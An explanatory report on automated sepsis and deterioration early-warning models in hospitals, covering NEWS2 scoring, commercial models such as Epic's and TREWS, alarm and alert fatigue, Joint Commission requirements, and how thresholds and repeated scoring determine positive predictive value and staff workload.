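# Automated triage and early-warning models in intensive care and emergency settings: alert fatigue, oversight and clinical accountability

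## How a patient's data become an alert at the bedside

An early-warning model is a computer program that uses the data in a hospital patient's record to estimate how likely the patient is to become dangerously ill in the next few hours. When the estimate passes a chosen threshold, the program sends staff an alert. Hospitals use these programs mostly to catch sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and deterioration, a serious worsening that ends in cardiac arrest, an emergency breathing tube, transfer to intensive care or death. Both tend to show first in small changes, such as faster breathing, a rising pulse and falling blood pressure, each of which seems unimportant on its own.

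### Three places to watch

An intensive care unit treats patients whose organs need constant support, many of them on breathing machines or drugs that maintain their blood pressure. A nurse there usually has one or two patients, and monitors continuously record heartbeat, blood pressure and oxygen level. The machines sound alarms so often that staff run short of attention.

On an ordinary ward, a nurse looks after many more patients than in intensive care and measures their vital signs only every few hours, so a patient can get worse between rounds without anyone noticing. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, a review of ward monitoring, gives estimates that 5% to 10% of hospital patients suffer a severe event, such as a cardiac arrest or an admission to intensive care. It also cites British data in which 23% of the events ending in sudden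 death were traced to a failure to recognise or respond to the decline.

Patients arrive at the emergency department unannounced and undiagnosed, and triage ranks them by urgency. A nurse asks what is wrong, takes vital signs and assigns a level, commonly one of five. The most urgent patients go first, regardless of when they arrived. The ranking is based on a few minutes' information, and a patient with a low rank can get worse in the waiting room. Some hospitals now also show triage nurses a machine-learning prediction, but *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) found only preliminary reports of this, without solid data on outcomes. In the four US health systems studied in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), between 39%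 and 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department.

### Alarm, score and model

A bedside monitor's alarm depends on one measurement. Staff set a range, such as a pulse between 50 and 120, and the alarm sounds within seconds when a reading falls outside that range. The alarm can sound the same whether the cause is a failing heart or a loose sensor.

An early-warning score combines several measurements. The best-known example is the National Early Warning Score, which Britain's Royal College of Physicians launched in 2012 and revised in 2017 as NEWS2. England's health service uses it as the standard score for adults. The nurse records breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two figures), pulse, consciousness and temperature. Each measurement gets 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal, and a patient on extra oxygen gets 2 more. *National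 Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) recommends an urgent review for a total of 5 or 6 and an emergency team for 7 or more. A doctor should also see any patient who gets 3 points on a single measurement. The college advises against using the score for children under 16 or pregnant women, whose bodies react differently to illness, and it tells staff to act on their own concern whatever the total. A computer can add up the points, but the points and trigger levels stay the same, and anyone can check the total by hand.

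Developers build a machine-learning model by fitting it to the records of many past patients whose outcomes they know, to find which combinations of values came before bad outcomes. The inputs can include blood tests, medicines, age and existing illnesses as well as vital signs. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built its first sepsis model as a logistic regression, in essence a weighted sum turned into a probability. The second version adds together many small decision trees. Such methods can pick up interactions that a points table leaves out, but they need more and cleaner data, as *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026) points out. The models that hospitals have installed work mainly from what staff have charted, which is much less detailed than the continuous signal on the monitor.

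### Sepsis, and who comes when someone calls

Early sepsis is hard to recognize because fever, confusion and a fast pulse have many other causes. In Wong and colleagues' data, about one in ten patients who met the criteria for sepsis died in hospital, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the other patients. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, fluids and, if fluids fail, drugs to raise blood pressure. They also remove the source of infection where a surgeon can reach it.

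How quickly antibiotics are needed depends on the patient. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), whose guidelines set the international standard, recommends giving them ideally within one hour when the patient is in septic shock (dangerously low blood pressure) or when sepsis is probable. For a patient without shock in whom sepsis is only possible, it suggests a quick investigation, then antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. If infection looks unlikely, doctors can withhold antibiotics and keep monitoring the patient. Kathryn Pendleton, who directs a medical intensive care unit, described this to CHEST Physician as a retreat from the absolute one-hour rule towards one based on risk. The campaign rates the certainty of the evidence for all of these time limits as very low. Speed plainly matters for a patient in shock, but when sepsis is doubtful, an alert is better treated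 as a reason to examine the patient than as an order to give antibiotics.

A rapid response team often checks on the patient after an alert. These are critical-care staff whom any ward can call when a patient is getting worse. They examine the patient, start treatment and help decide whether the patient needs intensive care. Kaiser Permanente (2024), an American health system, reports that its team's nurse also works with the ward physician and, where needed, a social worker or palliative care specialist to keep the plan in line with what the patient wants.

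### One patient, link by link

This example follows an invented patient, a 71-year-old woman on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. The hospital's software calculates NEWS2, chosen here because its arithmetic is easy to follow; the steps would be the same with a machine-learning model. At 08:00 her pulse is 92 and her other measurements are normal, so she scores 1. In the Royal College of Physicians' response chart, *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), the minimum frequency of measurement for a total of 1 to 4 is every four to six hours. Staff who take her next set at 14:00 are therefore following the chart.

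By then she scores 6 on the college's points chart, *The NEWS scoring system* (2017). She gets 2 points for breathing 22 times a minute and 1 point each for an oxygen saturation of 95%, a systolic pressure of 108 mmHg, a pulse of 104 and a temperature of 38.4 °C. She gets none for consciousness or oxygen use, because she is alert and breathing room air. A monitor with its pulse range set at 50 to 120 would not have sounded an alarm.

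The software can use a patient's data only once they are in the record. Suppose a nurse writes a patient's vital signs on a slip of paper, answers a call from another bed and types them in at 14:50. Until then the software has only the morning's values. Some systems depend on staff entry by design. The ward model eCART recalculates when someone documents a vital sign and ignores readings streamed from monitors until a health professional confirms them, according to *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite*, an entry in the Coalition for Health AI's public register. This rule keeps readings from loose sensors out of the score, but it also means that late charting delays the alert.

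At 15:00 the software recalculates. If the nurse had skipped the breathing rate, which takes a minute to count, and the software had treated the missing value as normal, the total would have been 4 and a sick woman would have looked fairly well. Missing data also affect machine-learning models. Epic advises users of its second sepsis model to discard scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count is back, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues had to exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at their four sites because the patients met the criteria for sepsis before the model had produced a usable score.

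Her score of 6 is above the threshold of 5 for an urgent call. Any threshold will treat some similar patients differently. With a systolic pressure of 112 and a temperature of 38.0 °C, she would have scored 4 and set off no urgent call, though a doctor at the bedside could hardly have told the difference.

The alert now has to appear where somebody will see it. It may be a pop-up that interrupts the user, an entry on a dashboard, a higher place for the patient on a worklist or a pager message. Many pop-ups appear only when someone opens the patient's chart. An emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once and never open the right chart in time. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) explains that the University of California San Diego sent alerts from its sepsis model, COMPOSER, to nurses for this reason.

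The alert then has to reach the right person. In the invented case, it could go to the surgeon named in the record, who is in the operating theatre, or to a nurse whose shift has ended. In San Diego, the nurse decides whether to pass the warning on. In over half of cases, nurses chose the reply that they would tell the doctor immediately, and they closed only about 6% of alerts without giving a reason. Patients whose nurse said they would tell the doctor got antibiotics sooner, but the nurses may have chosen that reply for the patients who looked most ill. At Kaiser Permanente, a specialist nurse working off site reviews the record first and then contacts the rapid response nurse at the hospital.

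A colleague sees our patient's alert at 15:20 and phones the ward doctor, who is busy with another emergency and arrives at 15:50. The Royal College of Physicians asks hospitals to keep acute response teams available around the clock and free of other clinical duties. These teams are expensive, but a hospital that buys the software without providing one gives its existing staff more calls to answer.

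The doctor finds a tender abdomen and suspects that the join in the bowel is leaking. She takes blood cultures, orders antibiotics and a scan, and calls the surgeon. She could instead have put the fever down to the operation, or the drug could have been delayed in the pharmacy. Another patient with the same score might have been given antibiotics without having an infection. This woman gets her first dose at 16:30, two and a half hours after the nurse took her pulse, and the software accounts for ten minutes of that time.

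### Counting right and wrong alerts

Four measures describe how well a model sorts patients. The counts below are invented, for 1,000 patients of whom 50 develop sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the system flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, here 30 of 125, or 24%, so a nurse who answers every flag will find sepsis about one time in four.

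PPV depends heavily on how common the condition is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients developed sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 6 correct flags and 99 false ones, a PPV of about 6%. PPV also depends on whether one counts scores or patients. If a model scores a patient every 15 minutes, the score can cross the threshold dozens of times in one stay, and the PPV per score can be several times lower than the PPV per patient. Wong and colleagues found a PPV of 2% to 4% for single scores over the next four hours and 13% to 26% for whole hospital visits.

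The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. It is calculated without setting a threshold. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) likens an AUROC of 0.5 to a coin flip; an AUROC of 1 is perfect. Vendors like to quote this figure, but it doesn't show how many alerts a nurse will get. If the condition is rare, most of a model's alerts can be false even when its AUROC is high.

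Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians receive so many alerts of little value that they pay less attention to alerts and respond to them less. Clinicians call it alarm fatigue when the alerts come from bedside monitors. According to Amusa and colleagues, nurses at two Duke University hospitals ignored 86% of the alerts from a system built on the National Early Warning Score (NEWS).

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. It can lead a clinician to follow a wrong alert, or to overlook a sick patient because no alert came.

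### The systems in use

Six systems come up again and again in the research and in hospital purchasing, nearly all of it American.

- The Epic Sepsis Model scores emergency and admitted patients every 15 minutes. Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still ran version 1.
- The Epic Deterioration Index predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care among ward patients, and hundreds of hospitals use it, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*.
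- TREWS, a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins University that the company Bayesian Health sells, puts a flag such as "sepsis risk high" in the record. It was running in 13 hospitals of the Cleveland Clinic (2025), an investor in the company, and Healthcare Brew's *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor* dates the announcement of its clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration to 12 May 2026.
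- COMPOSER predicts sepsis up to four hours ahead and sets aside cases unlike those it learned from; its developers' published trial covered two emergency departments in San Diego.
- eCART predicts death or transfer to intensive care in adults on ordinary wards. Its maker's figure of more than 400 US hospitals, in CHAI's *AgileMD*, also counts those using the company's treatment pathways, so the number running eCART itself may be smaller.
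- Advance Alert Monitor scans almost 100 items in each record every hour, aims to give 12 hours' warning, and runs in all 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California, where nurses handle more than 16,000 alerts a year, by Kaiser Permanente's count.

Most of these figures come from the sellers or owners, and staff do not act on every installed model. Drawing on a broader federal survey, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of US hospitals used some predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About nine in ten of those used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, a category that covers more than sepsis and deterioration. About half of the hospitals surveyed responded. Among those, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital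 systems had predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals.

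## How too many alarms cause real ones to be missed

An alert helps a patient only if somebody stops to look. Each false alarm takes a nurse's time and gives the nurse a reason to expect the next one to be false too, so adding warnings can make patients less safe. Most measurements of this effect come from bedside monitors, which sound far more alarms than early-warning models do, but the models' alerts go to the same staff.

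### How many alarms there are

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports the first comprehensive count of monitor alarms, covering all five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) medical centre during March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. (Kaiser Permanente's yearly count for its ward model works out at about two alerts per hospital per day.) Four nurse scientists compared 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms with the recorded tracings and judged 88.8% false.

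A patient brushing their teeth probably set off one false alarm for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can kill. Other alarms are true but require no action, and researchers call these non-actionable. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, the monitors caught 168 real runs of ventricular tachycardia, but only 12 reached 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Those 12 came from six patients, five of whom died. Staff had to pick them out of 3,861 alarms for the same rhythm that month.

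Much of the noise came from a few patients' monitors. One patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat had a pulse averaging 130 to 135, and the default upper limit was 130. Nobody raised the limit, and the monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days. Another patient, whose heart signal was too weak in most of the leads, accounted for 45% of all the alarms that the nurse scientists checked, so the figure of 88.8% depends heavily on that one person. A nurse can therefore make a unit considerably quieter by adjusting the settings for one or two patients.

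Newer counts come from other kinds of unit and use different definitions of an alarm, so they can't show whether things have improved since 2013. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) counted 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments over two months. In the two larger departments, an alarm went off every 30 seconds on average. About 85% were technical, meaning the monitor could not get a reading, typically because of a loose sensor.

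*Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) draws on 13.5 million alarms from 7,163 intensive care patients at the Charité hospital in Berlin. It cites earlier studies in which fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms were actionable. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (Masabo, Waswa and colleagues, 2026) reports 565,413 alarms from just 49 newborns in a Nairobi hospital in 2021 and 2022, and 87% of the alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. More than half of the oxygen alarms were for readings above the upper limit. The study protocol advised staff to switch off that limit for babies not receiving extra oxygen, but they did not always do so.

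### Why staff stop responding

Staff may leave an alarm unanswered because they no longer notice it, have learned to doubt it, or are busy with another patient. The cause matters to a hospital because the remedies differ.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) uses the word desensitisation for the idea that repetition alone makes people respond less to an alert, whether or not it is accurate. If that is right, staff would respond most when an alert is new and less with each passing month, and hospitals should retire old alerts or change how they look. Some evidence for this comes from a study the paper cites, in which the response to alerts asking clinicians to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

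The "cry wolf" explanation is that people miss real alarms because too many alarms are false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers of safety systems usually set thresholds very low to avoid missing anything, and most of the resulting alarms are false. Operators then trust the alarms less and respond more slowly or less often. Their response rate may settle near the share of alarms that prove real, a habit psychologists call probability matching. Someone who has found one alarm in ten to be real and answers about one in ten is being fairly rational, but the one they answer may not be the real one. On this explanation, a new colour or sound would achieve little, and responses would recover only if the alarms became more reliable, through better sensors, a better model or a higher threshold.

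Laboratory work on driving suggests that false alarms are especially harmful. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, an early warning that was right 80% of the time helped people spot a road hazard about 0.4 seconds sooner. In a second experiment, the errors included false alarms, and the warnings no longer helped, although they were still right 80% of the time. Hazards were not equally common in the two experiments, though, which may partly explain the difference.

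The simplest explanation is lack of time. A nurse who is helping one patient to breathe can't respond to another patient's monitor, even if she trusts it. If lack of time is the cause, responses should get worse when alarms are frequent or staff are short, and the remedy is more staff, fewer tasks or a person whose job is to respond. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Elven Mitchell, a rapid response nurse at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to assess every one, which he says takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente says that it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams. A bedside monitor that was right half the time would be excellent, but a nurse can silence a monitor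 in seconds, while a full assessment takes much longer.

The Swedish departments provide a partial test. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to acknowledge the most severe alarms and 132 seconds for less severe ones. It took 128 extra alarms an hour to add one second to the delay for severe alarms, but only about five to add a second for less severe ones. Staff under pressure seem to have prioritized the urgent alarms and let the others wait. Several of the 20 people Johansson and colleagues interviewed spoke of being busy elsewhere, and one nurse mentioned the boy who cried wolf. No one was assigned to watch the central screens, and a physician said colleagues may leave an alarm unanswered because they think it is someone else's problem.

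Ancker and colleagues tested whether alert fatigue is better explained by desensitisation or by cognitive overload, in which clinicians get more uninformative alerts than they have the attention to sort. They studied 112 primary care clinicians in New York from 2010 to mid-2013, using records of about 1.27 million reminders, such as a vaccine falling due, and 326,000 drug warnings. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference. Of six newly launched reminders, only the one for flu vaccine had acceptance that peaked early and then declined, and many patients had probably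 been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

These results favour removing repeated alerts over redesigning alerts to look new. They are not conclusive for hospitals, because the clinicians worked in outpatient clinics, nobody checked which alerts were correct, and visits per year is a poor measure of how rushed a person is at a given moment. Other research is mixed, and an influential review of prescribing systems found no relation between the number of alerts and the share clinicians overrode. As Klopfenstein and colleagues acknowledge, nobody yet knows whether cutting non-actionable alarms reduces fatigue. Removing a useless alert does at least save the time it takes to dismiss it. In *From Sentiment to Signal*, Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026) propose that each unit agree on how many alerts a day it can handle before anyone starts training the model.

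### When an override is the right decision

Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of the alerts in prescribing systems, according to the review that Ancker and colleagues cite, and nurses at the two Duke hospitals ignored 86% of alerts. These figures don't measure fatigue, because if nine alerts in ten are wrong, a clinician who judges every one correctly will override 90% of them. Clinicians also know things that the software can't get from the record. In the New York clinics, nurse practitioners accepted drug warnings from the same software about four times as often as physicians did, and Ancker and colleagues suggest that physicians' longer training in pharmacology may be one reason. A participant in the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue from the hospital's alerts because they were so poor that staff did not rely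 on them.

An override rate can also fall without anyone paying more attention to alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate dropped from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. If the hospital had removed 50 of every 100 alerts, all of them ones that pharmacists always overrode, and pharmacists had responded to the rest as before, there would be 43 overrides among the remaining 50 alerts, which is 86%.

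To detect alert fatigue, researchers have to check whether the overrides were appropriate. In a study of warnings about the blood thinner warfarin, also cited by Ancker and colleagues, experts reviewed patients' charts and identified inappropriate overrides. The only factor associated with these was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is better evidence of harm from alert burden than any override rate, because it concerns mistakes rather than all overrides.

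Video can also show whether staff neglect urgent alarms along with trivial ones. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children, for a total of 551 hours. Of the 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and the median response took 10.4 minutes. Nurses responded much faster to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, in 1.2 minutes, as HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports. The delays endangered none of the children, and Bonafide told HealthDay that the nurses were "doing a great job predicting which alarms were going to be important". But response times rose by 15% with every hour of a shift, which skill at picking out important alarms does not explain. And with only 50 actionable alarms, the study could easily have missed a rare disaster.

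Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, found that nurses in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns were similarly selective. They filmed the rooms of ten infants for 2,369 hours. When a critical alarm sounded with no nurse in the room, one came within 90 seconds only 26% of the time. Nurses were more likely to come for a slow heartbeat than for low oxygen. They were also more likely to come when the alarm lasted longer or the infant's condition was unstable. The typical low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds, so many must have stopped before a nurse could reach the room.

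Neither video nor chart review is practical for millions of alarms. Klopfenstein and colleagues instead wrote rules for a computer to search the record after each alarm. The alarm counts as actionable if staff changed breathing support or medication within a set time. The method is fast, but it is flawed for studying fatigue because it would count a real emergency that staff ignored as non-actionable. Charité also has a validated questionnaire on how much stress alarms cause staff and how staff cope, but as of 2025 nobody had used it to test a remedy.

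### Deaths, and what the Joint Commission requires

In April 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned them about alarms in *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals*. The warning lists 98 alarm-related events that hospitals reported between January 2009 and June 2012, of which 80 ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function. It also cites 566 alarm-related deaths reported to the US Food and Drug Administration between January 2005 and June 2010.

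In 2010, a 60-year-old man was in intensive care after a tree branch struck his head. His heart rate climbed, his oxygen level fell, and the monitor sounded alarms for both. Staff did not respond until about an hour later, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. He had irreversible brain damage and died several days after the injury.

These reports establish that patients die after staff miss alarms, but not how often, because hospitals report voluntarily. The Joint Commission warns against drawing conclusions about frequency from them. It calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor, but the reports also list alarms that staff had wrongly switched off (36 events), missing or inadequate alarm systems (30), alarms that were not audible everywhere (25) and wrong settings (21). The categories overlap. For example, a nurse may well switch off an alarm because it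 has sounded needlessly all day.

The Joint Commission turned the warning into a requirement in two stages, in January 2014 and January 2016, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Joint Commission 2014 National Patient Safety Goals released*. In January 2026 the commission moved this requirement into a new set of goals without adding others, according to OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025).

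Under the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), a hospital must identify its most important alarms. It has to consider staff's views, the risk to patients if an alarm goes unanswered or malfunctions, whether the alarm is needed or merely adds noise, the hospital's own incidents, and published guidance. For the alarms it identifies, it must then have written policies on:

- suitable settings, and when staff may change them or disable the alarm
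- who has authority to set limits, change them or turn them off
- how staff monitor and respond to the alarms
- how staff check that each alarm is accurate, working and noticeable.

The requirement sets no maximum number of alarms and no response time, so a hospital could comply and still be very noisy. It also doesn't mention alerts from predictive models, but a hospital that uses a model could apply the same list to its alerts, especially the question of who may change a threshold. A separate requirement calls for written criteria describing the early signs of deterioration and what staff should do about them.

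### The BioButton at UC Davis

In 2023 UC Davis Health in California introduced the BioButton, a small sensor worn on the chest, in its bone marrow transplant unit. The device continuously measured heart rate, temperature and breathing, and sent an alert when they changed. Melissa Beebe, a nurse with 17 years at UC Davis, told Scientific American that the alerts flagged a change in vital signs without specifics, and that she often followed them up and found nothing. She was already worried about some patients from her own observation, and the alerts gave her more to check.

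Beebe, who is also a union representative, had asked for a formal discussion with management before the launch. Nurses wanted to know how quickly they had to respond and whether the sensor would work on different body types, and she said they got few clear answers. Managers said the sensor could help detect bleeding in the brain, a particular risk for these patients. Beebe objected that the earlier signs are slurred speech, poor balance or difficulty waking the patient, none of which the sensor measured.

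The hospital stopped using the sensors after about a year. Beebe said the hospital was finding that nurses noticed the really sick patients much faster than the device did. UC Davis Health was more guarded, saying that it had piloted the BioButton alongside its existing monitors and chose not to adopt it because the alerts offered no clear advantage. Both accounts agree that the device added little to what staff already had, but neither includes figures for alerts, false alerts or response times, so the case can't show that the device caused alert fatigue.

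Other wearable monitors have had similar trouble. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerting, of which 30 found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. *From perception to response* describes one sensor that produced 972 alerts, about 90% of them technical. Reviewers judged 33 of the remaining 94 to be true. The same review cites a study in which continuous monitoring detected low oxygen in 98% of patients after abdominal surgery, while routine rounds detected it in 16%. Sensors like these pick up changes that nurses' rounds miss, but the studies did not consistently record whether anyone examined or treated the patient as a result.

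## Setting the threshold and counting the alerts it will produce

Before switching a model on, a hospital can use simple arithmetic to estimate how many alerts it will send. The hospital needs the model's sensitivity and specificity at the proposed threshold, the share of its own patients who develop the condition, the number of patients the model will cover, and how often the model will score each one. Published evaluations often stop after the first step of the calculation, which assumes the model scores each patient only once.

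### One score per patient

*Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) gives the formula for positive predictive value (PPV), in which prevalence is the share of patients who develop the condition.

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients, 70 of whom (7%) develop sepsis, and the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%. The model flags 56 of the 70 and misses 14. It also wrongly flags 15% of the other 930 patients, or about 140. The PPV is 56 ÷ 196, or about 29%.

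Because PPV falls as the condition gets rarer, a hospital can't rely on the PPV from a study of sicker patients. Small differences in specificity also have a large effect on PPV. Romero-Brufau and colleagues assume that deterioration occurs on general wards about twice per 100 patient-days. At that rate, a score with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a PPV of 66%. If specificity drops to 96%, the PPV halves to 33%.

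Raising the threshold makes the model flag fewer patients, both with and without sepsis. If a higher threshold gives the first hospital a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, it gets 42 true alerts and about 47 false ones, and the PPV rises to 47%. Staff have 93 fewer false alerts to answer, but the model misses 14 more patients with sepsis.

### Many scores per patient

A model in clinical use scores each patient repeatedly, and each score can trigger a false alert. The number of alerts per day is the number of patients, times the number of scores per patient per day, times the share of scores above the threshold.

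A 20-bed unit with hourly scoring produces 480 scores a day. If 1% of them wrongly cross the threshold, staff get 4.8 false alerts a day. If the model also sends 0.4 true alerts a day, the PPV per alert is 0.4 ÷ 5.2, or about 8%. Scoring the same patients with the same model every 15 minutes would produce about 19 false alerts a day if the error rate stayed at 1%.

Hospitals usually limit the repeats with a refractory period, a set time after an alert when the system sends no more alerts for that patient. This helps more when alerts come in runs. The table shows the same unit with a four-hour period, which silences the next three hourly scores.

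| | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | PPV per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refractory period | 0.4 | 4.8 | 8% |
| Four hours, alerts scattered at random | 0.4 | 4.7 | 8% |
| Four hours, false alerts in runs of four, true alerts single | 0.4 | 1.2 | 25% |
| Four hours, all alerts in runs of four | 0.1 | 1.2 | 8% |

In the last row, staff receive alerts about the same patients as before, but one per patient instead of four. The unit is much quieter, but an alert is no more likely to be correct.

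Real alerts seem to behave much like that last row. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) tested a model on past records from intensive care units at the Charité hospital in Berlin, with the threshold set to reach 80% sensitivity. Silencing repeat alarms for four hours cut the hourly rate per patient by about three-quarters, from 0.55 to 0.14 for patients without sepsis and from 0.74 to 0.18 for patients with it. The paper calls such rates plausible for intensive care but leaves open whether staff would accept them. "Plausible" seems generous, since a rate of 0.14 would still mean 67 false alarms a day on a 20-bed unit where nobody had sepsis.

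A refractory period can also silence an alert that staff need. If the model flags a patient at 08:00 and the period lasts 12 hours, the system cannot send another alert as the patient gets worse, even when sepsis begins at 19:00. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), using scores from Epic's second sepsis model at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC, calculated score by score, fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. They explain that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early alert, which then blocks the ones closer to onset. The calculation may overstate the harm, because a nurse who examined the patient after the early alert might have kept a closer watch afterwards. But if staff dismissed that alert, they would get no second warning for eight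 hours.

Other rules remove repeat alerts without silencing them for a fixed period. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026), which predicted low blood pressure during surgery, tested requiring two high scores in a row before an alert. It also tested keeping an alert active until the score fell below half the threshold, so that a long spell of high scores counted as one alert.

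A model's sensitivity and specificity don't show how its alerts will cluster, so the hospital has to replay past records through the model. Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* with P-WIN, a model for a children's intensive care unit. They ran it over two years of admissions, scoring every 1, 2 or 12 hours, with refractory periods of 0, 12 or 24 hours. For each combination, they varied the threshold and plotted the alerts per patient-day against the share of emergencies that had an alert in the preceding 24 hours. Staff can use such a curve to see how many more alerts they would get if they wanted to detect more emergencies. One point on it, for example, corresponded to detecting 80% of emergencies with about ten alerts per 12-hour shift in a 100-bed unit.

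### Why counting by patient flatters a model

An evaluation by patient measures the share of patients who developed sepsis that had crossed the threshold at any point beforehand. That share can be very different from the probability that a patient who has just triggered an alert will develop sepsis in the next few hours, which is what the nurse receiving the alert needs to know.

Tuttle and colleagues measured the Epic model's performance by patient and by individual score for the same 31,951 hospital stays. By patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or six false alerts for each true one. By individual score, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

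Much of the gap comes from which scores each method uses. For a patient with sepsis, the count by patient used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which the researchers could find only because they already knew when sepsis began. It left out earlier alerts for that patient, though staff would have had to deal with them. For a patient without sepsis, it used only the highest score of the stay, so ten false alerts counted as one. There was also little time for false alerts in patients without sepsis, whose median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis.

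The size of the gap varies. Across Wong and colleagues' four health systems, AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 by visit and from 0.75 to 0.85 by score, according to Tuttle and colleagues. Counting by patient doesn't always raise the AUROC. On the Berlin records, *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* found an AUROC of about 0.67 whether it used each patient's highest score or every hourly score. Patients without sepsis had longer records there, so they were more likely to have a high score by chance. When the researchers matched the two groups for length of record, the AUROC by patient rose by 0.08. A third method, which takes a single score six hours before onset, gave 0.61. So a buyer can't compare two models by AUROC unless both AUROCs were calculated the same way.

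Counting by patient has a more predictable effect on PPV, because it merges repeated false alerts. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports that P-WIN had a PPV of 12% by admission and 4% by alert in the same three months. A hospital should ask a vendor for the PPV per alert, together with the scoring interval, the refractory period and the number of hours within which an event counts. That time limit is partly a matter of judgement. If sepsis begins nine hours after an alert, the alert is false under an eight-hour limit and true under a twelve-hour one.

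### From alerts to staff time

The number needed to evaluate (NNE) is how many patients or alerts staff must assess to find one true event. It equals 1 divided by the PPV, so it is 3.5 for the 1,000 admissions above and 13 for the hourly alerts on the 20-bed unit. Romero-Brufau and colleagues argue that a warning score can be useful with a PPV well below 50%, the level under which doctors would usually reject a diagnostic test. A false warning leads to a brief assessment, while the event it is meant to catch may be fatal. They compare two sample scores. One has an AUROC of 0.93 and catches 85% of events, with an NNE of 9. They judge the other, with an NNE of 3, more manageable, although its AUROC is only 0.88 and it catches 70% of events.

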